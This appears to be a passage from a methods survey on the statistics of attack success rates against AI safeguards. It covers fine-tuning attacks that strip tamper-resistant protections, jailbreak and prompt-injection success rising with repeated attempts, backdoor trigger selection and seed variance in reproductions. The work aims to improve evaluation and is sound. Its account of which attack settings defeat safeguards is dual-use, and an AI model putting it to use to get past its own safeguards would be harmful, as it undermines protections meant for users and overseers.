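In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six safeguards other than RepNoise and TAR, which could have been unusually fragile. The six included Vaccine and VAA, and were tested on four open models. They fine-tuned each protected model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and continued well past the first pass through the data. They measured harmfulness (from 0 to 1) and general ability at 21 points in each run.

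The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average and by 0.022 to 0.520 in individual runs. An increase in every run is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that starts near zero can hardly become less harmful. Comparing protected with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

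VAA did work on one model, Zephyr, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But even before any attack, the protected Zephyr scored lower on the test of general ability than the ordinary version, at 0.425 compared with 0.664.

Zloczower and colleagues used one seed for every attack and one for every safeguard, and they state that the three learning rates are separate settings, not repetitions. Their study therefore shows what longer training does, but not how much the outcome varies between seeds. The differences of about 0.01 between safeguards on Llama-3.1 are not enough to rank them. VAA's success on Zephyr could also depend on the seed, as RepNoise's protection did.

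*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also supports the broad result. It evaluated 21 open models, some with added safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched over the attacker's settings separately for each pairing of model and attack. Safeguards added during safety training largely failed against the resulting attacks.

The range of settings tested can also determine which safeguard looks best. *Antibody* (2026) compared its new safeguard with a rival, Booster. The harmfulness of the model protected by Booster climbed steeply as the attack used more epochs or a higher learning rate. With the new safeguard, harmfulness stayed below 10% at every number of epochs tested and began to increase significantly only at a high learning rate. The two would have looked more alike in a test limited to mild settings. However, the new safeguard's developers ran the comparison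 themselves, and the experience with RepNoise and TAR is a reason to wait for an independent one.

A longer fine-tuning attack does not always succeed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, leaving less to recover later. To gauge the strength of its attacks, the paper compares them with those in earlier studies of models with more than a billion parameters. Its attacks used the most training steps and the most distinct examples, yet the filtered models still appeared resistant. The comparison is approximate because models, data and settings differ between papers, and one earlier study described its attacks as extensive but did not report their length.

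### Which way the error runs

The narrow evaluations in the RepNoise and TAR papers made the attacks look weaker and the defences stronger than they were. The results of Zloczower and colleagues suggest that the same is true of other safeguards that developers test only against short attacks. Critics of single runs have the opposite concern, that they make attacks look too strong.

If the claim is that a safeguard stops every attacker, limited testing can hide its failures but is unlikely to produce false ones. A poorly chosen learning rate, a short training run or an unlucky seed can make an attack fail, which counts in the safeguard's favour, but no choice of settings can make an attack succeed on a model that nobody could break. The same reasoning applies to Raina and colleagues' overconfident classifiers, where the attack failed because its search failed.

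A paper that makes claims about typical use can also overstate the risk. An aggressive learning rate may remove more safety than most developers would lose by accident, so the attack success rate measured at that setting would be higher than in ordinary use. Whether readers need the typical result or the worst case depends on the threat they have in mind.

Harmfulness scores can also overstate the success of an attack that damages the model. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. In another, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. The attack in the second run removed some of the model's safeguards but also most of its usefulness.

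## Average run, worst run or best attempt

An attack success rate can be too high only in comparison with some true value, and people who disagree about overestimation may have different true values in mind. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular input against a particular victim model. Three quantities could then serve as the true value:

- Mean success is the average of p over all inputs and all the victims a training recipe could produce.
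- Worst-victim success is the average of p over all inputs for the most vulnerable of those victims.
- Success after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over inputs and victims. It counts an input as a success if any of k attempts works, and the formula assumes that no attempt learns from earlier ones.

A randomly chosen run gives an unbiased estimate of mean attack success, but it usually underestimates success in the worst run or the best attempt. The same figure can therefore overstate an attack's average success and understate its danger.

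Worst-victim success also depends on how many victims the researcher considers, so a "worst case" is hard to interpret without that number. If success rates are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the most vulnerable of three victims will average about 83%, the most vulnerable of ten about 86% and the most vulnerable of 100 about 90%.

### What the attacker can repeat

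The relevant quantity depends largely on who controls each source of chance.

| Attack | What the attacker can repeat | What the attacker cannot choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded input or jailbreak against a deployed model | The attack, until the operator blocks it | The victim's training seed |
| Poisoned examples in someone else's training data | Rehearsals on the attacker's own models | The seed of the real training run |
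| Backdoored model that the attacker trains and uploads | The whole training run | What users do with the model afterwards |
| Fine-tuning attack on downloaded weights | The whole attack | The seed the developer used to build the safeguard |

An attacker can usually make many attempts but has only one victim model to attack. The success rate against the most vulnerable victim model matters more to a developer, who needs to know how bad an unlucky training run could be. It also matters if the attacker can search many organisations' models for a weak one.

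The success rate from the best of several runs can be realistic for one kind of attacker and misleading for another. Lelle's 58% success rate with five poisoned examples was the highest of three seeds, which averaged 26%. Someone who slips five examples into another person's training data should expect something closer to the average. Someone who trains and uploads adapters can make three, test them and publish the best, so 58% is more realistic for them.

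### Two attacks with the same average

Suppose attack A succeeds on half the inputs against every victim. Attack B succeeds on every input against half the victims and on no inputs against the rest. Both have a mean success rate of 50%, but the success rate against the most vulnerable victim is 50% for A and 100% for B.

Suppose ten companies each train a spam filter by the same recipe. Attack A gets half its messages past each filter. Attack B gets all its messages past about five of the filters, on average, and none past the rest. The chance that all ten filters block attack B is about 1 in 1,000.

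Which attack is more dangerous depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who can choose among the ten companies would prefer B, but one who must target a particular company and needs only one of ten different messages to get through would prefer A. If each message has a 50% chance of getting through, A succeeds 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), while B fails whenever that company has one of the resistant filters.

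A single run measures A correctly, apart from sampling error. For B it gives either 0% or 100%, so it is always off by 50 points, although the errors average out over many runs.

Real attacks can come close to either pattern. The success rate of Dirkson and colleagues' synonym attack barely changed between victims, as in A. The results for the RepNoise safeguard were closer to B, because it withstood one of the attacks with two seeds but not with the third.

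### Ten attempts at 20%

A single run also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed with repeated attempts on the same victim. Suppose one attempt per input succeeds on 20% of inputs. If every input has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, ten attempts will succeed on 89% of inputs (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the attack always succeeds on the same fifth of inputs and never on the others, ten attempts will still succeed on only 20%. Retrying the failed inputs once would distinguish the two cases, because the retry would succeed on about a fifth of them in the first case and none in the second.

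The table compares these cases with a mixed case and with results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Claude results, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Case | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 20% chance | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
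| The same fifth of inputs always succeeds | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half the inputs have a 40% chance, the rest none | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| The same, if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

Ten attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well as they would have if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, but 100 attempts did much worse than they would have on that assumption. Differences in difficulty between test cases would explain this, because attacks on the easy cases succeed early and only the hard ones remain.

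*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how failure rates fall as attempts are added. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Across a set of problems, the failure rate shrinks more slowly, following a power law, if enough of the problems have a very small chance of success on each attempt. Earlier researchers had found this slower decline in repeated attempts at jailbreaking, mathematics and coding.

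According to VentureBeat, one prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. Calculating the success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate is therefore a poor substitute for making the attempts.

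### When one success is enough

Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one full answer, and earlier refusals only waste time, so mean success is a poor measure of this threat. Mean success matters more for a spammer, because each blocked message is a loss.

Repeated sampling alone can produce successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods counted a success. When they drew 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, a judge model counted a success on half the requests.

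An attacker gains even more from one successful fine-tuning attack, because it produces a model without its safeguard that the attacker can keep and copy. The MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) tested such attacks on TAR, the safeguard that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR made models harder to tamper with, but the same attack succeeded from some random initialisations and failed from others.

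Zhang calls this a critical risk because an attacker needs the safeguard to fail only once. Qi and colleagues' repeated attacks on TAR support that view. If an attack worked from only a quarter of starting points, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once 94% of the time, while a researcher who tried one would usually report that the safeguard had held.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how reliable single answers are in ordinary safety tests. Larsen gave four open models 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 20 answers to each request, one for every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Part of this variation came from the unclear boundary between partial compliance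 and the other two labels. Merging partial compliance with one of them lowered the average from 25% to 18% or 11%, depending on which label it was merged with.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common label among the 20 answers 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared only answers given at the same temperature, a single answer matched the most common of five labels 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

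A single test can make a model look worse than it usually is if it happens to produce a rare harmful answer, or better if it produces a refusal. But the most common label describes only typical behaviour. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, Larsen's standard treats refusal as the correct result, although a persistent attacker would probably get an answer.

Larsen also estimated how many tries such an attacker would need. In the 454 pairings of model and request where at least one of the 20 answers complied fully, the median expected number of tries before the first such answer was two. If the expected number is one divided by the compliance rate, as is usual, the model complied at least half the time in about half of those pairings, so many of these requests often succeeded without retries. Answers were by far the least consistent for requests for copyrighted material,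 which made up about an eighth of the set.

The estimate also leaves out most attacks that usually need many more than 20 tries to succeed. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would produce no compliant answer in 20 tries about 82% of the time, so it would usually be missing from the 454.

### A search that stopped too early

An attack can also fail because the researcher gave it too little time. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked retrieval models, which rank passages by how well they match a query. The attack makes small changes to an irrelevant passage, such as misspelling or moving words, until the passage ranks first. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist these changes.

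| Search | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 variants per step | 72% | 9% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 variants per step | 99.7% | 78% |

The training seems to remove almost nine-tenths of the attack's success with the smaller search, but it removes about a fifth with the larger one, which can test 16 times as many variants.

The training did make the attack harder. In the larger search, the average number of steps rose from 63 on the ordinary model to 263 on the hardened one, counting each failure as 512 steps. If the search stops at 128 steps, attacks that would have succeeded later count as failures, so the training appears to block attacks that it only slows down.

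The larger budget here means a longer and wider search, not reruns with new seeds. Repeating the small search many times might not have found the same weaknesses.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

These arguments are about how much danger a model faces. Many attack papers instead claim that a new method beats an older one. That claim concerns average performance with the same budget, and giving the new method more attempts can make it look better even if the method hasn't improved.

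Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation had a published success rate of 89%, while GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 output settings and selected the most promising of the 392. GCG searched for 500 steps but got only one answer from its final prompt. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers.

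Chouldechova and colleagues suggest matching the attacks more closely by counting successes over 392 of the prompts GCG produced during its search. Without a test like that, the 58-point gap does not show which attack is better.

They also tested how much the output settings contributed by drawing 49 answers per request under each setting from two sizes of Llama 2. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and repeated attempts turned those small chances into successes.

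A jailbreak should therefore have to outperform simply repeating the unaltered request. One earlier comparison gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried each unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. Most of the apparent 57-point gain could have come from repeated attempts, though the remaining 5 points are only a rough estimate because the judges were not identical.

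Allowing one attack more answers per request than another can reverse their ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time when it could draw up to 25 answers per request. DeepInception, which wraps requests in layers of fiction, succeeded 32% of the time with only one answer. When both could draw up to five, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

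Attacks that are allowed the same number of answers may not use the same resources either. Nguyen and colleagues note that some attacks also need a second language model or heavy computation to prepare each prompt. To compare attacks fairly, researchers have to state which resource they hold equal.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, sampling 100 answers per request will produce at least one false success on 63% of the requests where every answer failed. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 answers, checking only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, twice the judge model's figure. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

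A single reported success rate can overstate how well an attack works on average and understate how often it succeeds when an attacker tries several configurations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR jailbreak on Mistral-7B in nine configurations, combining three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average was 39.7%. For 88% of requests, at least one of the nine configurations succeeded.

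The average is low partly because it includes the one-round versions, which few serious attackers would choose. With three rounds, the three templates averaged 59%, so the best result was 10 points above average instead of 29. Reaching 88% took three searches per request, so comparing it with a rival attack would be fair only if the rival also had three searches.

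## When variation between runs becomes overestimation

The case that single-run reporting inflates attack success has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most published attack success rates come from one run.
2. Attack success varies from run to run.
3. The run that researchers publish tends to be a favourable one.
4. Published success rates are therefore too high.

The first two premises show only that published rates are imprecise. If every team publishes the only run it made, some rates will be too high and others too low, but their average will be about right. A team that uses the default seed also chooses it without knowing what rate it will give. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the default seed gave the lowest of three rates on one version of Llama and the highest on the other.

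The conclusion therefore depends on the third premise, which is in tension with the first because a team that made only one run had no others to choose from. The teams best placed to publish a lucky run are those that made several and reported one, but readers cannot tell which a team did unless the paper gives the number of runs. In Bethard's audit, articles with a single fixed seed were twice as common as articles that kept the best of several, and Bethard expected the fixed seeds to understate performance.

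### What picking the best run adds

If the results of several runs are independent and normally distributed, the best of them averages:

expected best run = average of all runs + c × standard deviation

The multiplier c depends only on the number of runs. The table shows c multiplied by three different standard deviations. The smallest, 0.7 points, is about what Dirkson and colleagues found when they retrained classifiers. The largest, 19 points, is typical of Lelle's backdoors near the threshold.

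| Runs tried | c | Excess if the deviation is 0.7 points | Excess if it is 4 points | Excess if it is 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 29 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of runs, so the spread between runs usually matters more. Trying ten seeds on a stable attack adds about one point, while trying three on a very unstable attack adds about 16.

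Picking the best run overestimates attack success less when the success rate is near 100%, because runs usually vary less there and none can exceed 100%.

The formula also fails for attacks that usually succeed completely but occasionally go wrong, as Zhang and colleagues' backdoor seems to have done. If four runs in five reach 100% and the fifth reaches 60%, the formula gives an expected best of three runs above 105%. The best of three is actually almost always 100%, about 8 points above the average.

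### Ways to select a result

The most direct kind of selection is trying several seeds and reporting the best result. Selection can also affect comparisons between a new attack and an old one. Suppose the two attacks are equally good, but a team runs the new one with five seeds, keeps the best result, and runs the old one only once. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new attack will appear better five times out of six. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the new attack will lead by 4.7 points on average.

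Researchers can overestimate a new attack's advantage over an old one without acting in bad faith, because they naturally keep working on their own method until it performs well. Tuning hyperparameters can bring a real improvement, unlike trying more seeds, but the old attack might have improved just as much with the same tuning.

Publishing only favorable results is a third way that variation between runs leads to overestimation, even if every team runs each attack only once. Suppose many teams each compare two equally good attacks, one new and one old, and publish only if the new one scores higher. About half the teams publish, and the average published lead is 4.5 points. Half of that lead comes from lucky runs of the new attack and half from unlucky runs of the old one. This is the clearest way for the first and third premises to both be true.

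Researchers studying backdoor attacks can also test several triggers and report only the best result. Zhang and colleagues reported the best trigger for each label in their experiments on pretrained models. But an attacker who uploads a backdoored model cannot know which trigger will work best after someone else fine-tunes it. Finding out would require sending many test inputs to the fine-tuned model, which its owner may not allow. The best trigger's success rate therefore overstates what this attacker should expect.

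### Keeping the best of three seeds

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) openly describe how they selected seeds. They trained a language model to paraphrase texts so that a sentiment classifier would mislabel them. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful paraphrases and often gives very different results with different seeds. The trained model writes 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one changes the classifier's answer and passes automatic checks, including those for meaning and grammar.

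Roth and colleagues tested eight combinations of training temperature and method of generating paraphrases. For each combination, they trained with three seeds and kept the run that did best on validation data, which was separate from the test set.

Choosing the best run on validation data overestimates attack success less than choosing it on the test set. A run can come out best because its seed produced a stronger attack or because the inputs happened to suit it. Both raise the published result when researchers choose a run by its test score and report that score. When they choose on validation data, only the stronger attack carries over to the test set.

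Suppose luck in training and luck in the choice of evaluation examples each have a standard deviation of 4 points. If researchers train an attack three times and report the highest test score, they will overstate the attack's average success rate by 4.8 points on average. If they instead choose the run with the highest validation score and report its test score, the overstatement falls to 2.4 points. That test score is an unbiased estimate for the run they kept, but it is too high as an estimate of what someone else would get by training the attack once.

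Roth and colleagues then made a second choice, this time from the test results. For each dataset, they compared the best of their eight combinations with other attacks. On film reviews the choice probably mattered little, because two combinations that used the same generation method tied at 85.5% and the next best reached 66.0%. On financial news, the best scored 88.1% and the next best 83.6%, a difference of seven texts out of 159.

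The paper describes the variation between seeds as substantial, and some runs failed to train properly, so choosing the best of three could have added more than a few points. The paper also doesn't explain why its text gives the best generation method's success rates as 61.9% on film reviews and 82.0% on financial news, while its table gives 85.5% and 88.1%. If the lower figures are averages over runs, choosing the best run added about 24 points on film reviews and 6 on financial news. The lower figures could also be left over from an earlier draft.

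Roth and colleagues' attack also looks strong without selection of the best run. On a third dataset, where classifiers sort questions by the kind of answer expected, its average success rate over three seeds was 95.8% on one victim model and 97.9% on another, compared with 91.2% and 94.1% for the strongest rival. On the two datasets where they kept the best run, that rival did better than their attack but needed at least 20 times as many queries to the victim.

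### Repeating published attacks

If researchers tend to publish lucky runs, independent repeats should give lower success rates on average. The expected drop equals the amount by which selection inflated the original result. For example, it is 3.4 points when researchers report the best of three runs and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points. Three reproduction studies allow a rough test of this.

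*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) made the earliest comparison, between the success rates of attacks in its open-source library and those in the original papers. The attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and targeted BERT and LSTMs, an older kind of network. Of the 18 comparable rates, the library's was higher in 14, equal in one and lower in three. On average it was 3.2 points higher, whereas selection would make it lower.

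Some of these differences have known causes. The library's version of a genetic attack follows stricter language rules, and its success rate was 73% instead of the published 97%. Another attack had more synonyms available, and a third was tested on LSTM victims whose word representations made them easier to fool. Ten comparisons were not affected by these changes, and the library's success rate was higher in eight of them. The library also used its own trained victims, so the remaining gaps could come from the victim, the code or both.

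In a much larger test, *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks from the papers, with the original code as a guide for 22 of them. They tested each attack on a victim model from its paper and matched the other settings and the judge where feasible. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Fourteen were higher, 14 were lower and two were equal, with differences ranging from 16 points below to 20 above.

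Given that spread, the average difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Taken at face value, the result suggests that published rates are at most about 3 points too high on average.

However, the reproduction process favored higher scores. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to repair it. Attacks that scored too high received no such check. The repairs reduced the average gap on six hard cases from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the average over all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates, which would be consistent with some selection in the original papers.

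The smaller gap suggests that faulty rebuilding caused up to about half of the shortfall on those six attacks. The share could be lower, because an attack chosen for an unusually low score tends to score higher when rerun, even without repairs. Fang and colleagues also kept a repaired version only if it scored at least as well as before, so their procedure for checking published results has a small selection effect of its own.

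People who reproduce an attack generally know the reported success rate. They are more likely to look for a bug when their result is below that rate than when it is above it, so reproductions can hide some of the inflation they are supposed to detect.

Readers can also introduce overestimation when they choose among published results. Of the 30 jailbreaks, the half with published success rates of at least 90% averaged 3.2 points lower when rebuilt, while the other half averaged 3.7 points higher. Part of this comes from the ceiling at 100%, but any set of noisy results sorted this way will produce a similar pattern. A reader who picks the attack with the highest published rate is likely to pick one that was partly lucky, even if every paper reported a run chosen without regard to its result.

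The third study, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), repeated attacks that reword hateful texts so that automatic detectors miss them. It first used the same 120 texts as the original study. Most of the 12 comparable success rates were within a point of the published ones, and the largest difference was a fall of 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the original figures were accurate for those texts and detectors. We can learn little from it about the effect of seeds, because nobody retrained the detectors and many of the attacks follow fixed rules.

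When Becker and colleagues drew 120 new texts from the same dataset, success rates were 6.2 points lower on average. They think the original texts were too easy. For one detector, the original researchers had used a lower cut-off to choose texts than to score the attacks, and six of their 120 texts passed as harmless before anyone altered them. The original set also contained a smaller share of texts from jailbroken models than the dataset it came from.

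The six texts can account for only part of the 6.2-point fall, which is an average over two detectors. Even if every attack would otherwise have failed on them, they would add only 5 points, and only for that detector. Chance differences between the samples of texts probably contributed too. At a success rate of 80%, the difference between two samples of 120 has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Every attack was tested on the same texts within each sample, so an easy sample would raise all the rates together.

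The success rates changed by 4 to 5 points on average on texts from a different group of language models, but in no consistent direction.

None of the three studies finds the consistent drop that widespread selection of lucky runs would cause. They are weaker evidence about backdoor attacks because none of them tested those attacks, and seeds can matter most there.

### Looser rules and larger search spaces

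Published attack success can be too high for reasons unrelated to seeds. An attack that rewords a film review should preserve the review's meaning, because a classifier is right to change its answer when a positive review becomes negative. Attack software enforces this with automatic limits, such as a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one, and looser limits make it easier for an attack to succeed.

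In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average ratings on three datasets were between 3.05 and 3.41, close to "not sure". The researchers then tightened the similarity limits until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker.

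On five datasets, making the attack stricter cut its success rate against BERT from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%, a drop of 71 to 88 points depending on the dataset. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the stricter attack succeeded between 53% and 87% of the time. Removing the grammar checker instead raised success by less than 2 points.

The higher rates are accurate measures of how often the classifier changed its answer. They are overestimates only if a successful attack must also preserve meaning, which was TextFooler's stated aim. The lower rates may be too low, because strict automatic limits probably reject some acceptable rewordings.

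Roth and colleagues' paraphrase attack may also count some failures as successes, despite its automatic checks. In a small blind test, three of the researchers judged that 59% of its successful paraphrases kept the original sentiment, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack. The definition of success could therefore affect that paper's results far more than the choice between three seeds.

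Loose limits also make it hard to tell which attack is better. A word-substitution attack combines a search space, which is the set of rewordings it may try, with a search method, which determines what it tries next. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an earlier genetic attack, but the two attacks differed in both. When Morris and colleagues gave the two search methods the same limits, the genetic one did slightly better, by 3.9 points under TextFooler's limits and 1.4 under the strict ones. TextFooler's advantage had come from looser limits. Under those limits, though, its search needed only 77 queries per input, while the genetic search needed more than 3,000.

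In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem more widely. They ran ten versions of common search methods in three search spaces against one BERT classifier of film reviews.

| Source of replacement words | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| WordNet, a dictionary of related words | 53.4% | 65.8% |
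| HowNet, a dictionary based on units of meaning | 48.8% | 82.4% |

Moving a search method from the first space to the last raised its success rate by 31 to 61 points. The search method matters too, especially with HowNet, where the best and worst were 34 points apart. But comparing search methods across spaces can be badly misleading. With HowNet, replacing words in random order succeeded more than twice as often as the best search method did with GloVe. Researchers who introduced both a new search method and a larger space could easily credit the method with the whole improvement.

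Small details of the code can also have large effects. For five jailbreaks, Fang and colleagues compared versions that AI agents built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers reported 77.0%. They chose some of the five jailbreaks because those had shown large gains earlier, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

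### How much of a gap seeds can explain

The table compares the effects of seeds with those of other changes. The first two rows give standard deviations between runs, and the others give changes in the success rate.

| What changed | Study | Size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the victim model, with a fixed attack | Dirkson and colleagues | About 0.7 |
| Rerun of a jailbreak on the same model | *MIXAT* | 0 to 19 |
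| New sample of 120 texts | Becker and colleagues | Average fall of 6.2 |
| Original code available when rebuilding a jailbreak | Fang and colleagues | Average rise of 19.8 |
| Search space, from GloVe to HowNet | Yoo and colleagues | Rise of 31 to 61 |
| Stricter limits on meaning and grammar | Morris and colleagues | Fall of 71 to 88 |

If two papers run the same fixed attack on the same released classifier and inputs, seeds explain none of the difference in their success rates. If each paper trains its own classifier and the results vary as little as Dirkson and colleagues found, two single runs will usually differ by about a point. Picking the best of five runs would add another 0.8 points. Seeds are therefore unlikely to explain why TextFooler's success rate on IMDB reviews was 85% in the original paper and 100% in the TextAttack library.

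For jailbreaks that involve chance, seeds could explain much more. The rates in *Jailbreak Foundry* differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ignoring direction. Two unselected runs would differ that much on average if the standard deviation between runs were about 5 points, well within the range that *MIXAT* found. But differences in the code or the judge could produce the same gaps. Separating these causes would require repeating both the original and the rebuilt attack with several seeds, which none of the three reproduction studies did.

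For a backdoor near its threshold, as in Lelle's experiments, selecting among seeds could by itself account for a 20-point gap.

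## What reporting several runs would change

Researchers who repeat an experiment can report how much the attack's success rate varies, so readers can judge whether a gap between two attacks is larger than chance would produce. Some ways of repeating the experiment reveal much more of this variation than others.

### A design for comparing attacks

The following design works for any attack where researchers can train the victim models themselves.

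1. Train several victims by the same recipe, changing every random choice each time.
2. Run every attack on every victim with the same inputs. If an attack involves chance, repeat it with several seeds on each victim.
3. Tune all the attacks with equal effort, which means the same number of settings tried and the same limits on queries. Use separate victims and inputs for tuning.
4. Report the mean success rate, the spread between victims, the spread between attack seeds, the rate on the most vulnerable victim and the result of every run.

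With five victims, two attacks and four seeds per attack, this takes five training runs and 40 attack runs.

The first step asks for every random choice to change because runs that share a choice tend to err in the same direction. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over k such runs as:

variance of the average = σ²/k + ρσ² × (k − 1)/k

Here ρ is the correlation between runs. More runs shrink the first term but not the second. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial weights, the average of up to 100 runs was at best about as precise as the average of two fully independent runs.

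Even when all victims are attacked on the same inputs, the denominator of the success rate differs between them, because it counts only the inputs that each victim classifies correctly before the attack. Keeping only the inputs that all victims classify correctly would solve this, but it would probably remove many of the easiest targets. Reporting after-attack accuracy on all inputs gives every victim the same denominator without removing any inputs.

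To separate the two kinds of spread, a researcher averages the runs on each victim and then subtracts the part that attack seeds contribute:

variance between victims ≈ variance of the victims' averages − variance between attack seeds ÷ seeds per victim

If each victim is attacked with four seeds, the victims' average success rates have a variance of 17, and repeated attacks on one victim have a variance of 4, then the variance between victims is 17 − 4/4 = 16, which is a standard deviation of 4 points.

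Some attacks need a different version of the design. With a released chat model, researchers can vary only the attack seed, and their results apply only to that model. For a backdoor, they could combine several sets of poisoned examples with several training seeds, which would separate the effects of the two. Lelle's experiment left these effects mixed. To test a safeguard against fine-tuning, researchers could build it with several seeds and attack each version several times.

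### Why pooled runs look too precise

Five victims with four attack seeds each produce 20 success rates. It is tempting to treat these as 20 independent results, but the four runs on one victim share whatever makes that victim easy or hard to fool. With V victims and A attack seeds on each, and leaving aside the choice of test inputs:

variance of the mean ≈ σ²(victim)/V + σ²(attack seed)/(V × A)

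Suppose five victim models are each attacked with four seeds, and the standard deviation is 4 points between victims and 2 points between attack seeds. The standard error of the mean is then √(16/5 + 4/20), or 1.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±5.1. Treating the 20 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.9 points and an interval of ±2.0, which would contain the true average only about two times in three. Running 100 attack seeds on each victim would still leave a standard error of 1.8 points, because there would be only five victims.

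Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same mistake in ordinary tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave one model's score a standard error of 0.44 points, but accounting for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. The problem may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

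For training experiments, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the training seed as the unit of repetition and notes that 200 test questions are not 200 independent seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated the effect of ignoring this distinction. Where seeds caused most of the variation, 95% intervals based only on test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs made those intervals narrower but no more likely to contain the true difference.

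### Ranking two attacks

If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, five runs give a 95% interval of about ±5 points (2.78 × 4/√5). That standard deviation is well above the 0.7 points that Dirkson and colleagues measured for a fixed attack on classifiers, and well below the 19 points of the least stable attacks.

If each attack is run once on its own victim model, and single-run results have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two attacks' results has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. An attack that is truly 3 points better than another will then score lower about 30% of the time.

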